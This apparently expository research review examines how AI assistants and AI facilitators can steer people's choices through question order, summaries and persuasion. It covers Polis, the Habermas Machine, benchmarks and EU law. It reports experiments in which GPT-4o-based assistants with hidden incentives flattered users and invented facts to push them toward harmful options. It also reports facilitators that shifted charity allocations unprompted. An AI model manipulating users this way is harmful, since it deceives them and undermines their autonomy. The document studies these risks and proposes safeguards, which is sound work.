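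Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, this share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive assistant, 3 points in the group with neutral descriptions, and 1 point in the search group. Most people who had kept their book therefore still kept it after learning this. This is only weak evidence that the steering did no harm, since someone can be content with a decent book without knowing they would have preferred another.

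### Hidden incentives and suggested words

The harm is easier to see when one option is clearly best. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. Some assistants had a hidden incentive that gave them 100 points for getting the user to prefer a particular harmful option and none for the good one.

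In the emotional problems, 42.3% of people's preferences shifted to a harmful option after talking to this assistant, compared with 12.8% after talking to a neutral one. In the purchasing problems, the figures were 61.4% and 28.3%, though the paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%. Giving the assistant a list of established manipulation tactics did not significantly change these rates.

All participants saw the same four options, in random order, before the conversation began, so neither omitted options nor their initial order can explain the result. The assistant was free to argue, flatter and invent facts, so advocacy probably explains most of the effect. Its influence was also hard to notice. In the purchasing problems, only 13.2% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, although the researchers hadn't asked about this directly.

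Autocomplete is a less obvious case because the writer can accept or reject what it suggests. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph about whether social media is good for society. People whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

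Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work to other social issues in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). In two experiments with 2,582 participants, people's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci found this surprising because both approaches have helped people resist misinformation.

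One explanation, from query theory, is that when the assistant supplies the first reason, the writer may find it harder to think of reasons on the other side. But the suggestions also expressed an opinion, and people may have found it convincing or assumed it was widely shared. An experiment could test the first explanation by giving everyone the same suggestions, half on each side, and reversing their order for some.

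Persuasive conversations don't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, another person or nobody. They rated the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and the AI advisers shared more facts and stated their opinions more often. Yet donations didn't differ between the groups. The advice may have raised some donations and lowered others, but the result is a good reason not to treat ratings of how convincing an assistant seems as evidence that it steers choices.

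### An experiment that would isolate agenda power

To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to randomize the order for each participant and have the assistant ask everyone the same questions in the same words, with the same options. They would need to write the questions in advance, because a live model might change its tone or wording along with the order.

The result would depend on when the questions stop. Suppose someone wants a flat that is cheap, central and quiet, and there are three on the list:

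| | Cheap | Central | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flat B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Flat C | Yes | No | Yes |

If the assistant removes flats after each answer and stops when one is left, the order of its questions determines which flat remains, even if the person would give the same answers every time. Asking about price and then location leaves A, location and then noise leaves B, and noise and then price leaves C, because each order skips a different question. If the assistant instead asks all three questions and then shows all three flats, the order can matter only by changing how the person thinks about the flats. Half of the participants should therefore get each version of the assistant.

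A random order would show only the average effect, which can understate an agenda setter's power. To measure that power, the researchers could borrow the random sponsorship from Salvi and colleagues, drawing a target flat at random for each participant. The assistant would choose each question from the prepared set after seeing the last answer. The comparison group would also have targets but get the questions in random order. Any difference in how often people chose their assigned target would come from real-time agenda control. Another group could have one question removed throughout, to compare the effects of omission and order.

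The researchers would also need to know whether people's priorities had changed. They could ask participants how much price, location and noise matter to them before and after the conversation. Asking beforehand might itself make people think of all three, so it would be best to ask the first time a week earlier, or to ask only some of the participants beforehand.

The choice should have real consequences, which would be easier to arrange with books or headphones than with flats. After choosing, people would see all the options side by side and could switch. A week or two later, the researchers would ask them whether they would make the same choice again. If people steered towards a target switched more often than the comparison group, the order had probably led them to something they liked less. If both groups switched equally often, the order may only have decided between options people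 liked about equally.

If order alone raised the share choosing the target from 20% to 27%, as first place did for the sponsored books, such an experiment would need about 600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. *Is That Clear?* had 90 in each group, and Salvi and colleagues had about 400.

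## AI facilitators in group deliberation

In the experiments on steering, one person talked to one assistant. An assistant that facilitates a group also influences what the members hear from each other. Several AI systems now support *deliberation*, in which people discuss the reasons for and against something before they decide. The organisers, the software and the participants each control part of the agenda.

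Suppose a city council wants residents' help with its high street. The council first sets the remit, which covers what residents may decide and who is invited. Someone then writes the opening question. "Should we close the high street to cars?" leaves little room for a resident who mainly wants public toilets, whereas "What would make the high street better?" lets that resident bring them up. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) warn in *Polis* against leading questions such as "Should we ban all guns?"

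In Polis, which Small and colleagues developed, participants vote on each other's short statements. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements that a divided group might agree on. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform runs small-group video discussions.

| Stage | Polis | Habermas Machine | Stanford platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remit and opening question | Organiser | Organiser | Organiser |
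| Who speaks | Anyone can submit a statement, but the organiser can reject it | Everyone writes an opinion | Participants join a queue |
| What comes next | Software draws a statement at random, with unequal chances | A fixed series of steps | Organiser's timed agenda, with prompts asking whether to move on |
| Summary | Software sorts participants into opinion groups | Software drafts statements and picks which to show | Software writes it |
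| Vote | Participants, on the statements they see | Participants, on the drafts they see | Participants, on the organiser's questions |
| Revision | Organiser, by replacing a statement | Software, using participants' critiques | Participants, by interrupting to correct the summary |

Participants vote in all three systems, but only on what the organiser or the software puts in front of them.

### How Polis picks the next statement

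Polis shows participants one statement at a time, and they can agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements, but can't choose which statement they see next. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations, half of which had at least 128 statements. In conversations with more statements than people could get through, the median participant voted on only 15% of those available, so the choice of which statements to show matters a great deal.

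The software draws the next statement at random, giving each one a weight called its *priority*:

priority = [*a* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 2^(3 − *S*/5))]²

Here *S* is the number of votes on the statement. The agreement rate, *a*, is the number of agree votes plus 1, divided by *S* + 2, and the pass rate, *p*, is calculated the same way from passes. *E* is the statement's *extremity*, which is higher when it separates people with different opinions. The last term starts at 9 for a new statement and falls towards 1 as votes come in. A statement's chance of coming up next is its priority divided by the total priority of all the statements the participant hasn't voted on.

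This table gives the priority of five statements, assuming for simplicity that *E* is zero.

| Votes so far | Priority |
|---|---|
| None | 5.06 |
| 10 agree | 6.35 |
| 5 agree, 5 disagree | 1.89 |
| 10 disagree | 0.05 |
| 10 pass | 0.0004 |

An extremity of 1 would multiply any of these by four, so an evenly split statement can overtake a unanimous one if it divides people along the conversation's main lines of disagreement.

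Polis is much more likely to show participants a statement that others have accepted than one they have rejected, even when both sets of votes express the same view. Suppose ten residents all accept "Remove cars from the high street" and all reject "Keep cars on the high street". Polis is then 121 times as likely to show the next resident the first statement as the second. Gelauff calculates that after 30 unanimous votes, it is 961 times as likely. Participants are therefore more likely to see an opinion if it is phrased so that they can agree with it.

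The first few votes also matter. Three passes in a row cut a new statement's priority to about an eightieth of what it was, and it may not be shown again for a long time. The process is therefore path dependent, and a statement that most people would support can disappear if the first three people who see it happen to pass. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* treats frequent passes as a sign that a statement is unclear or irrelevant, but acknowledges a debate about whether this also penalizes experts' statements for their technical language.

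Early participants have a different disadvantage. They can't vote on statements nobody has written yet, and only about 8.5% of participants come back for a second session. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) finds a similar problem in a simulated electorate. The average voter saw about four fifths of the arguments that existed on each side when they voted, but early voters had a much less developed set to draw on, which a better rule for selecting arguments would not fix.

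Before January 2018, Polis gave every statement the same chance instead of using these weights, and it did so again by accident between March 2025 and July 2026. According to a planning document in the Polis code, a newer version of the software didn't calculate priorities, so the server gave every statement equal weight. During those 16 months, Polis did not set the agenda by the rule in its documentation. Gelauff suggests using the bug as a natural experiment, since comparing conversations with and without the weights could show their effect.

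### What the organiser still controls

Small and colleagues want Polis to shift agenda-setting power from the people who run a conversation to those who take part. It has partly succeeded. Organisers wrote a median of 23 statements before voting started, and by the end these made up only 17.6% of the statements in the median conversation. But only about 16% of participants wrote any statements, and organisers could reject these participants' statements.

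In the 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify, organisers rejected about 45% of the 37,366 statements that participants submitted. A few large conversations account for many of these rejections, and the typical rejection rate was between 14% and 30%. Polis doesn't tell people whether the organiser has accepted their statement.

Many rejections are probably harmless. In a 2015 consultation about Uber in Taiwan, moderators cut nearly 200 statements to 98 by removing those that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. Gelauff also looked at 1,212 statements that organisers rejected after at least ten other people had voted on them. Participants passed on these significantly more often than on similar statements in the same conversation, but did not disagree with them significantly more often. This is some evidence that organisers were removing confusing statements more than unpopular ones.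 However, about half of the conversations used strict moderation, where nobody can vote on a statement until the organiser approves it, so statements rejected at that stage have no votes to examine.

In 2025 Colin Megill, one of the developers, proposed letting participants prioritise topics and using their choices to help select the statements they see. He suggested that about 30% of statements might come from topics the participant cares about, 30% from topics that matter to everyone, and 30% from the existing weighted draw. This would give participants more control, but they would have less of the conversation in common.

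### How the Habermas Machine drafts a group statement

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues introduced the Habermas Machine in 2024, naming it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in these steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?"
2. A language model uses these opinions to draft a large number of possible group statements, for example 32.
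3. A second model reads each member's opinion and predicts how much that person would agree with each draft. This produces a predicted ranking of the drafts for every member.
4. The system combines the rankings as if the members had voted, and shows the group the best draft or the best few.
5. The members rank the drafts they see and write critiques of the winner.
6. The system drafts new statements using the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, then repeats the simulated election. The members rank the results and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

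The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

In step 4, the system can use the *Schulze method*, which compares every pair of drafts. If one draft beats every other (a Condorcet winner), it wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method follows the stronger ones. Suppose that in a group of seven, draft A beats B by five votes to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three. The majority for C over A is the weakest, so A wins.

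The drafts have no order, so nobody can gain by changing the order, as a chair can under the amendment procedure. Influence over the outcome comes from which drafts are generated. If none of the 32 drafts mentions a member's main concern, no voting rule can select one that does, and the member has to raise the concern again in a critique. The outcome also depends on the second model's predictions. If it misjudges what a member wants, perhaps because they find it hard to put their views in writing, the system casts the wrong vote for them when it chooses what the group will see.

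The experiments involved 5,734 participants, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This advantage over chance was modest, but the machine took seconds to write a statement rather than the minutes mediators needed. Participants preferred the revised statements to the first versions, and groups were less divided afterwards. The results also held in a representative sample of people in the UK. When the researchers removed different parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to how highly people rated the statements.

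The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the statements written after the critiques gave minority opinions more than their proportional share. People who dislike a draft presumably have more to say about it, so a round of criticism may favour them.

A different counting rule would change this balance. In an earlier study from 2022, Bakker and colleagues tried several rules, from one that weighted everyone's preferences equally to one that considered only the most dissatisfied member. Whoever picks the rule decides how much a minority's objections count, even if they know nothing about the question being discussed.

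A group can also agree on a statement and still make a bad decision. The members write to the system instead of to each other, so they can't test an argument by questioning the person who made it. The system doesn't choose the question or manage a live discussion. Much of the work since 2024 has put language models into group chats to do some of those tasks.

### How the Stanford platform manages a discussion

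The Stanford platform manages live discussion mostly with a speaker queue and a timer. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) describes it as "self-moderating" because a group can use it without a human moderator. The organiser can set it up to follow *Deliberative Polling*, a method in which a sample of the public discusses an issue in small groups and answers a questionnaire.

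Participants who want to speak join a queue, and each turn lasts up to 45 seconds. If ten people spent 15 minutes on a topic, they would have time for 20 full turns, or two each. A person who wanted to talk for five minutes would need seven turns. The platform also nudges people to take part.

Each topic has a set time on the agenda. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the platform asks participants whether they want to keep discussing a topic or move on. So the organiser decides the topics and their order, while participants have some say in how long each one lasts. If the majority decides, six people out of ten could close a topic while the other four still have objections, but with no limit on discussion, those four could keep the group from ever reaching the next topic.

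A queue and a clock are easy to understand and treat everyone alike, but they make no allowance for someone who has raised an important point and needs another minute to explain it. Stanford HAI notes that a human moderator can also read body language. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation reports that Alice Siu, who helped develop the platform, has said the aim is to complement human moderators.

A speech transcribed on SayIt describes a version that uses more AI, for rooms of ten people. The software transcribes and summarises the discussion as it happens. Participants can interrupt to correct the summary or add a topic, and they vote during the discussion on which points to bring forward. This gives them control over the summary while it can still affect the conversation, though somebody has to notice a mistake and be willing to interrupt.

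### Do AI facilitators improve group decisions?

Groups often discuss what everyone already knows and miss information that only one member has. Researchers study this with a *hidden profile*, a task in which the facts each member starts with point to the wrong answer.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each good fact about a city counted as 1 and each bad one as −1, which gave Eldoron a score of 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the researchers distributed the facts so that Myloria looked best to each member, and members could discover Eldoron's advantage only by pooling their facts.

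They randomly assigned 281 groups to have no facilitator, a single written reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o. The AI posted a message every 90 seconds and replied when anyone addressed it. It got the least active members to contribute more, and its groups shared more information. Yet neither the AI nor the human facilitators had a significant effect on which city the groups chose. (The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so this isn't a comparison with professionals.)

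*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. In the study, 138 groups of three chose among three candidates for a faculty job. After each new chat message, GPT-5 scored three possible next steps from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate by presenting another option. If the highest score was above 70, it wrote the corresponding message. If anyone had posted in the meantime, it discarded the message and started again.

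This is a form of real-time agenda control, but the AI had no basis for favouring a candidate because the researchers didn't give it the candidates' ratings. It wrote to each member privately in some groups and to everyone in others.

| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three members chose the best candidate | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Facts shared about that candidate that only one member had (out of 6) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

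Better information sharing may not explain all of the large improvement in decisions. Even in the best condition, groups shared fewer than half of the six facts, and the increase with private messages wasn't statistically significant. A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the gain could have come from persuading a lone dissenter to join two people who already had the right answer. If the two were wrong, the same pressure would push a dissenter who was right toward the wrong answer.

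It isn't clear why this trial succeeded and the earlier one failed. This trial had smaller groups and a newer model, the model controlled when it intervened, and members earned a bonus for agreeing on the right candidate.

### Steering by a neutral facilitator

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied a decision that depends on people's values, unlike a hidden profile, which has a right answer. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities, and their decisions affected how the researchers donated $7,200. In the larger of two studies, each of 225 groups did this once without a facilitator, once with one that summarised the discussion, and once with one that stepped in when it detected problems such as people agreeing too quickly. Both facilitators were versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

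Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, perhaps because most groups nearly agreed without one. But they did change where some of the money went, although nobody had told them to favour or oppose any charity. The Global Fund for Women's share was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising facilitator than with none, and 5.5 points lower with the other. These shifts are sizeable, since an even split would give each charity about 33%.

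Parisi and colleagues looked for shifts in individual charities only as an exploratory analysis, and with nine charities and two facilitators, they had 18 chances to find one. Even so, luck is an unlikely explanation, because both of these results would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators often repeated a split that one member had proposed, even an unusual one, which made it a starting point for the others. That would explain why a summary can change how a group divides the money, but not why this particular charity received less.

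Participants clearly preferred having a facilitator, often because it made them feel included. But messages were still spread just as unequally among members, and people wrote slightly fewer (14 per round instead of 15). Córdova and colleagues also found no change in how unequally members contributed. Of the three trials, only the one with GPT-4o found that quiet members participated more, so asking people whether they felt heard is a poor way to find out who spoke.

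All three trials used models less capable than today's. A current model might summarise more accurately, but its mistakes might also be more influential.

### Who would agree to take part

People in these trials had signed up for a paid study, but people invited to a real deliberation can decline. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, asked 1,850 people in Germany how interested they would be in joining an online deliberation. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, drawn at random from a list of 12 that included choosing topics, summarising contributions and checking facts. Three of the descriptions mentioned human moderators, and the other three mentioned AI tools.

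| | Human moderators | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expected a good-quality deliberation | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the mention of AI caused the difference. But the respondents never tried an AI facilitator, and seeing both kinds of description may have drawn their attention to the contrast. Participants in the charity experiment liked their AI facilitators, though they were comparing them with having no facilitator. People may well prefer a human facilitator to an AI one and still prefer an AI facilitator to none.

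The gap was also larger among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who saw more benefits in it, so the loss of participants wouldn't be random. If a government used AI to run a public consultation on regulating AI, many of the people most worried about the technology might stay away. Their absence would shape the agenda before the discussion began, because fewer people would be there to raise their concerns.

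### Can a summary drop a minority's concerns?

Critics worry most about influence that nobody notices. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 people commenting on a transit plan, 200 of whom worry about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary could be accurate about the other 98% of comments but put these under "community impact" or leave them out. If the organisers then write the next question from the summary, participants never get to vote on the concern about the neighbourhood.

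A facilitator's choice of next question can have the same effect in a live meeting. If the facilitator asks "Shall we turn to the funding?", anyone who still objects to the route must interrupt to say so. Ranking comments can also hide people's views. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* warns that when platforms favour civil comments, they may make some legitimate viewpoints less visible. For example, the only comment that mentions a problem may be an angry one.

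Weinberg's example is hypothetical, and the trials provide little direct evidence on how often this happens. In the charity experiment, the facilitators tended to amplify unusual proposals instead of dropping them, and the Habermas Machine gave minorities extra weight. Neither result rules out the danger in a consultation with thousands of comments, where the software has to leave out far more. Researchers could measure it by listing the concerns in the original comments and counting how many of the common ones and how many of the rare ones appear in the summary.

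Polis partly addresses the problem of a large group outweighing a small one. Its report can rank statements by multiplying together the share of people who agree in each opinion group. Suppose one group has 900 people and the other has 100. A statement that 90% of the large group and 10% of the small group agree with has 82% support overall but scores only 0.09. A statement with 60% support in both groups scores 0.36 and ranks higher.

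This protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. Polis always divides participants into two to five groups, and most of the reports had only two. It also starts each new calculation from the previous one, so the result depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations and rose in 33 of those. Neither number is necessarily right, but the score gives no special protection to a minority that Polis has merged into a larger group. Gelauff also cites a 2024 experiment by Venkat in which people felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory than by the one from Polis.

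Defenders of AI facilitation reply that human note-takers also leave things out and human chairs also set agendas. In Fischbacher and Schudy's voting experiment, chairs usually put their own proposal first. The Brown Institute's *Self-Moderating Online Focus Groups and Deliberation* lists biased moderators among the problems that automated moderation should solve, along with a few people dominating the conversation and one topic taking up all the time.

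Many groups can't afford a human facilitator. Alsobay and colleagues found that professionals in the United States typically charge between $1,500 and $3,000 a day. For most meetings, the realistic alternative to an AI facilitator is no facilitator, which leaves the agenda to whoever talks most. AI can also translate contributions and let people take part when they have time. Weinberg describes how AI helped Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. A city with a small staff might otherwise have read only some of them or asked a multiple-choice question.

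These are good reasons to compare AI facilitators with what groups would have without them. But the comparison should also account for scale. A biased chair affects only the meetings they run, while the Polis bug changed the selection of statements in every conversation that used the affected software.

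## Standards and safeguards for individual users

In a group, any member can object to the facilitator's agenda. Someone planning a trip alone with an assistant has nobody else in the conversation to notice a missing question, so their protection depends more on how the company designs the assistant and what the law requires.

### When choosing an order counts as manipulation

Every conversation has an order, because the assistant has to ask something first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, in defending "nudging" people towards better choices, similarly pointed out that cafeterias have to put some food at the front of the line. If nobody can avoid choosing an order, choosing one can't be wrong in itself. CERRE's *Harmful Online Choice Architecture* (2024), a report on how websites and apps present choices, likewise treats "choice architecture" as a neutral term. Many designs help users,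 though some worsen their decisions.

An assistant has to present options in some order, but that doesn't make every reason for choosing an order acceptable. A doctor who has to mention one treatment first shouldn't choose it because a drug company pays them to promote it.

Suppose an assistant asks about price first and the user ends up with Hotel A, but would have ended up with Hotel B if it had asked about location first. The conversation is the same in every row of this table, and only the assistant's reason for asking about price first differs.

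| Reason for starting with price | Hidden intent? | Bypasses reasoning? | Would the user object on learning of it? | Does another order change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user said money was tight | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Cheap hotels pay the company commission | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |
| Users clicked more in training when price came first | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |

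The columns are four possible tests for manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses the first two to separate manipulation from persuasion, because manipulators often hide their intentions or exploit emotional and cognitive weaknesses to get around careful thought.

Hidden intent is a good reason to condemn an assistant that ranks options by commission. Intent is less useful as a test when the assistant learned its ranking from clicks and nobody chose the effects. Gabriel and colleagues also treat indifference to a person's interests as a warning sign, which could cover a company that never checks how the ranking affects its users.

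Looking for bypassed reasoning can miss an agenda setter's influence, because the setter can leave the user's reasoning intact. In List's national service example, the person reasons validly on both paths and reaches opposite conclusions. People also welcome some influences that bypass reasoning. Gabriel and colleagues describe lines painted closer and closer together before a dangerous stretch of road. Drivers feel that they are speeding up, so they slow down, and few would complain if they learned the reason for the spacing.

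Asking whether the user would object handles both of these cases better, but a user can be happy with a hotel without approving of how the assistant led them to it. Approval at the time is also a poor guide. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that they could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A fair test would therefore mean telling users about the other order and the reason for the one they got before asking whether they object,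 and preferably waiting until they had lived with the result.

Checking whether asking the questions in a different order changes the result requires no knowledge of anyone's motives. However, the check flags all three rows, including the helpful one, and would flag any honest conversation with someone whose preferences are circular. It can also miss an omission. If the assistant never asks about noise, the same hotel may win under every order of the questions about price and location.

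It is probably best to use reordering to find where the order mattered, and then ask whether the user would accept the reason for that order. The answer may depend on the user's relationship with the assistant. Gabriel and colleagues note that people expect advertising in a market, but that this may not excuse similar influence from an assistant that acts as a friend or therapist. A hotel chain's own assistant can reasonably list the chain's hotels first, but an assistant that people treat as an independent adviser should not.

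### Orders that help people decide

People also have good reasons to choose an order deliberately. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony recommend the *mediating assessments protocol*. Decision makers first list the factors that should determine their choice, then assess each one separately, using the facts relevant to it. They put off any overall judgment until they have finished. Then they look at all the assessments together and decide, and they may use their intuition to do so.

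An assistant helping someone consider a job offer could ask about the pay, the work, the colleagues and the commute before asking whether they want the job. If it asked for an overall opinion after discussing only the pay, the user might interpret everything else to fit that first impression.

The idea goes back to interviews that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, which predicted very little. He had them score six traits one at a time, and the total predicted soldiers' performance much better. An overall impression formed after scoring the traits predicted performance as well as the total did. This supports the protocol, but Kahneman also had interviewers ask more factual questions, so delaying the overall impression may not explain all of the improvement.

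Someone still has to choose the factors, and the first one may still influence how the others are judged. But the protocol keeps every option until the end, which prevents the kind of path dependence in which the assistant stops as soon as one flat is left. Comparing three flats on five factors takes 15 assessments, which is reasonable for choosing a flat but too slow for a small decision like what to have for dinner.

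For smaller decisions, a helpful order of questions can be much simpler. An assistant choosing a restaurant should probably ask about allergies first, because the answer rules out places where the user can't eat.

### A deliberative poll as the standard

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to judge an assistant's influence on many people at once. Its standard is the deliberative poll, a method that the Stanford platform can follow. Participants receive balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and the organisers measure their opinions before and after. If talking to an AI model moves opinions in the same direction as the poll, the paper treats this as some evidence that the model's influence is legitimate. People can accept this standard without agreeing on which opinions are right, as long as they agree that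 deliberative polling is a fair process.

The study used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. It then recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel.

About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Average shifts on the 65 proposals were positively related to the shifts in the original polls, while shifts after conversations about travel showed no such relationship. The six models' effects on opinions did not differ significantly overall.

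Unlike the polls, the conversations with the models did not bring people's opinions closer together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations (+0.03). The overall spread of opinions fell in the polls and rose slightly after the conversations, though the rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this.

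The benchmark would be useful for spotting a model that pushes opinion in a direction that deliberation doesn't. It is a weaker test of agenda setting because it compares people's final opinions, not how they reached them. An assistant could ask one-sided questions and still produce the same average shift as deliberation. Hewitt and colleagues accept this, and also that deliberative polls aren't free of bias, since experts choose the briefing material. If the organisers and the assistant both left out an important consideration, their results might match for that reason.

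No one holds deliberative polls on private choices, such as which hotel to book. For these, the standard could be what people choose when they see all the options side by side and have plenty of time. Researchers could then measure how often an assistant leads similar people to choose something else.

### Benchmarks of support for users' agency

Other benchmarks examine the assistant's behaviour directly. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they think support *human agency*, a person's capacity to shape their own future through their actions. Each model answered 500 simulated user messages for each behaviour, and another AI model graded the answers by deducting points from ten.

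Two of the behaviours are relevant to agenda setting. In one set of tests, the user left out crucial information. An assistant scored highest if it asked for that information and lost four points if it asked about something less important. The average score was 24%, but four of the latest models scored between 62% and 81%.

In the other set, users had an unusual priority, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicted with an ordinary benefit such as money. Assistants scored well if they respected the priority instead of steering the user towards the ordinary benefit. The average score was 42%. Anthropic's models averaged only 25%, although they did best across the six behaviours overall. An assistant that doesn't take an unusual priority seriously may also be unlikely to ask about it.

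The grades are reasonably credible, because the grading model agreed better with the average human rater than individual raters did with each other. But each test consisted of one message and one reply, so it couldn't measure the effect of a sequence of questions. A high score for asking questions also doesn't show that an assistant asks them fairly. In *Is That Clear?*, people who had answered clarifying questions accepted more faulty recommendations.

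*CogManip* (2026) covers longer conversations and defines 15 manipulation strategies. One of them, subtly shifting the focus of a conflict, is close to what Riker called heresthetic. A benchmark for agenda setting could go further by giving simulated users fixed preferences and giving the assistant a hidden incentive in half of the conversations. If users got their favourite option less often in that half, even when the assistant neither argued nor lied, the cause would be its choice of questions.

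### What the law and a developer's rules cover

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation since February 2025. It applies only when all of these conditions hold:

- A company sells or supplies an AI system, or someone uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
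- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

According to FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add purposefully manipulative and deceptive ones. The addition matters for the order in which an assistant asks questions, which may not count as subliminal because the user can see every question.

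The closest match to sequencing in the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* is "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some content to keep people from noticing other content. An assistant that kept asking about a pension fund's past returns so that the user never thought about its fees might fit this description. The company needn't have intended it, because the ban also covers techniques that a system picks up in training. But the Commission doesn't count manipulation that is merely incidental, provided the company has taken suitable precautions. (The guidelines are not binding, as Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Prohibited AI practices*, notes.)

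The harm condition excludes most everyday cases, such as a disappointing dinner, though losing much of one's retirement savings could be significant harm. The European Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

EU consumer law is more likely to apply when a company chooses the order of options to earn commission. It doesn't require significant harm. A misleading practice can be illegal if it is likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchasing decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision.

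Developers also publish their own rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* states that its models should help users make their own best decisions, which includes "avoiding steering users with an agenda". Here "agenda" means an ulterior aim, not a list of questions. Listing hotels in an order designed to sell a particular one would seem to break this rule, which concerns the aim of the steering rather than the method. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also commits the company not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy.

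These commitments are broader than Article 5 because they have no threshold for harm. But OpenAI wrote and interprets them, and an outsider who sees only one conversation can rarely tell why the assistant started with price.

### Showing the agenda at the start

An assistant could begin by saying, "I'm going to ask about price, location and noise. There are three flats to choose from. Is anything missing?" This makes omissions easier to notice. A user who needs parking, for example, can see that it isn't on the list. It also helps with myopia, because users know what is still to come. Looking ahead can backfire for a committee, but a single user who sees all the options can pick their favourite. The evidence for this safeguard is indirect and comes mainly from signs that order effects are weaker when people read a questionnaire themselves.

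When an assistant asks questions to narrow a list, it could show how many options each answer would remove. If it says "Choosing under £100 will remove 40 of these 52 hotels", the user may decide to look at the hotels before answering. The assistant will still have to narrow long lists, because it can't usefully show 5,000 books at once, and any list it does show will put some options first.

### Committing to an order in advance

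If the assistant has to set all its questions before the user's first answer, it can't steer the decision by adapting later questions to earlier answers. This restriction matters less for one user than for a committee, because the assistant gains nothing from extra rounds when a user ranks the options consistently.

Commitment can even help a seller. If the assistant selling insurance could commit to offering 100 units or nothing, the keen buyer could no longer gain by waiting.

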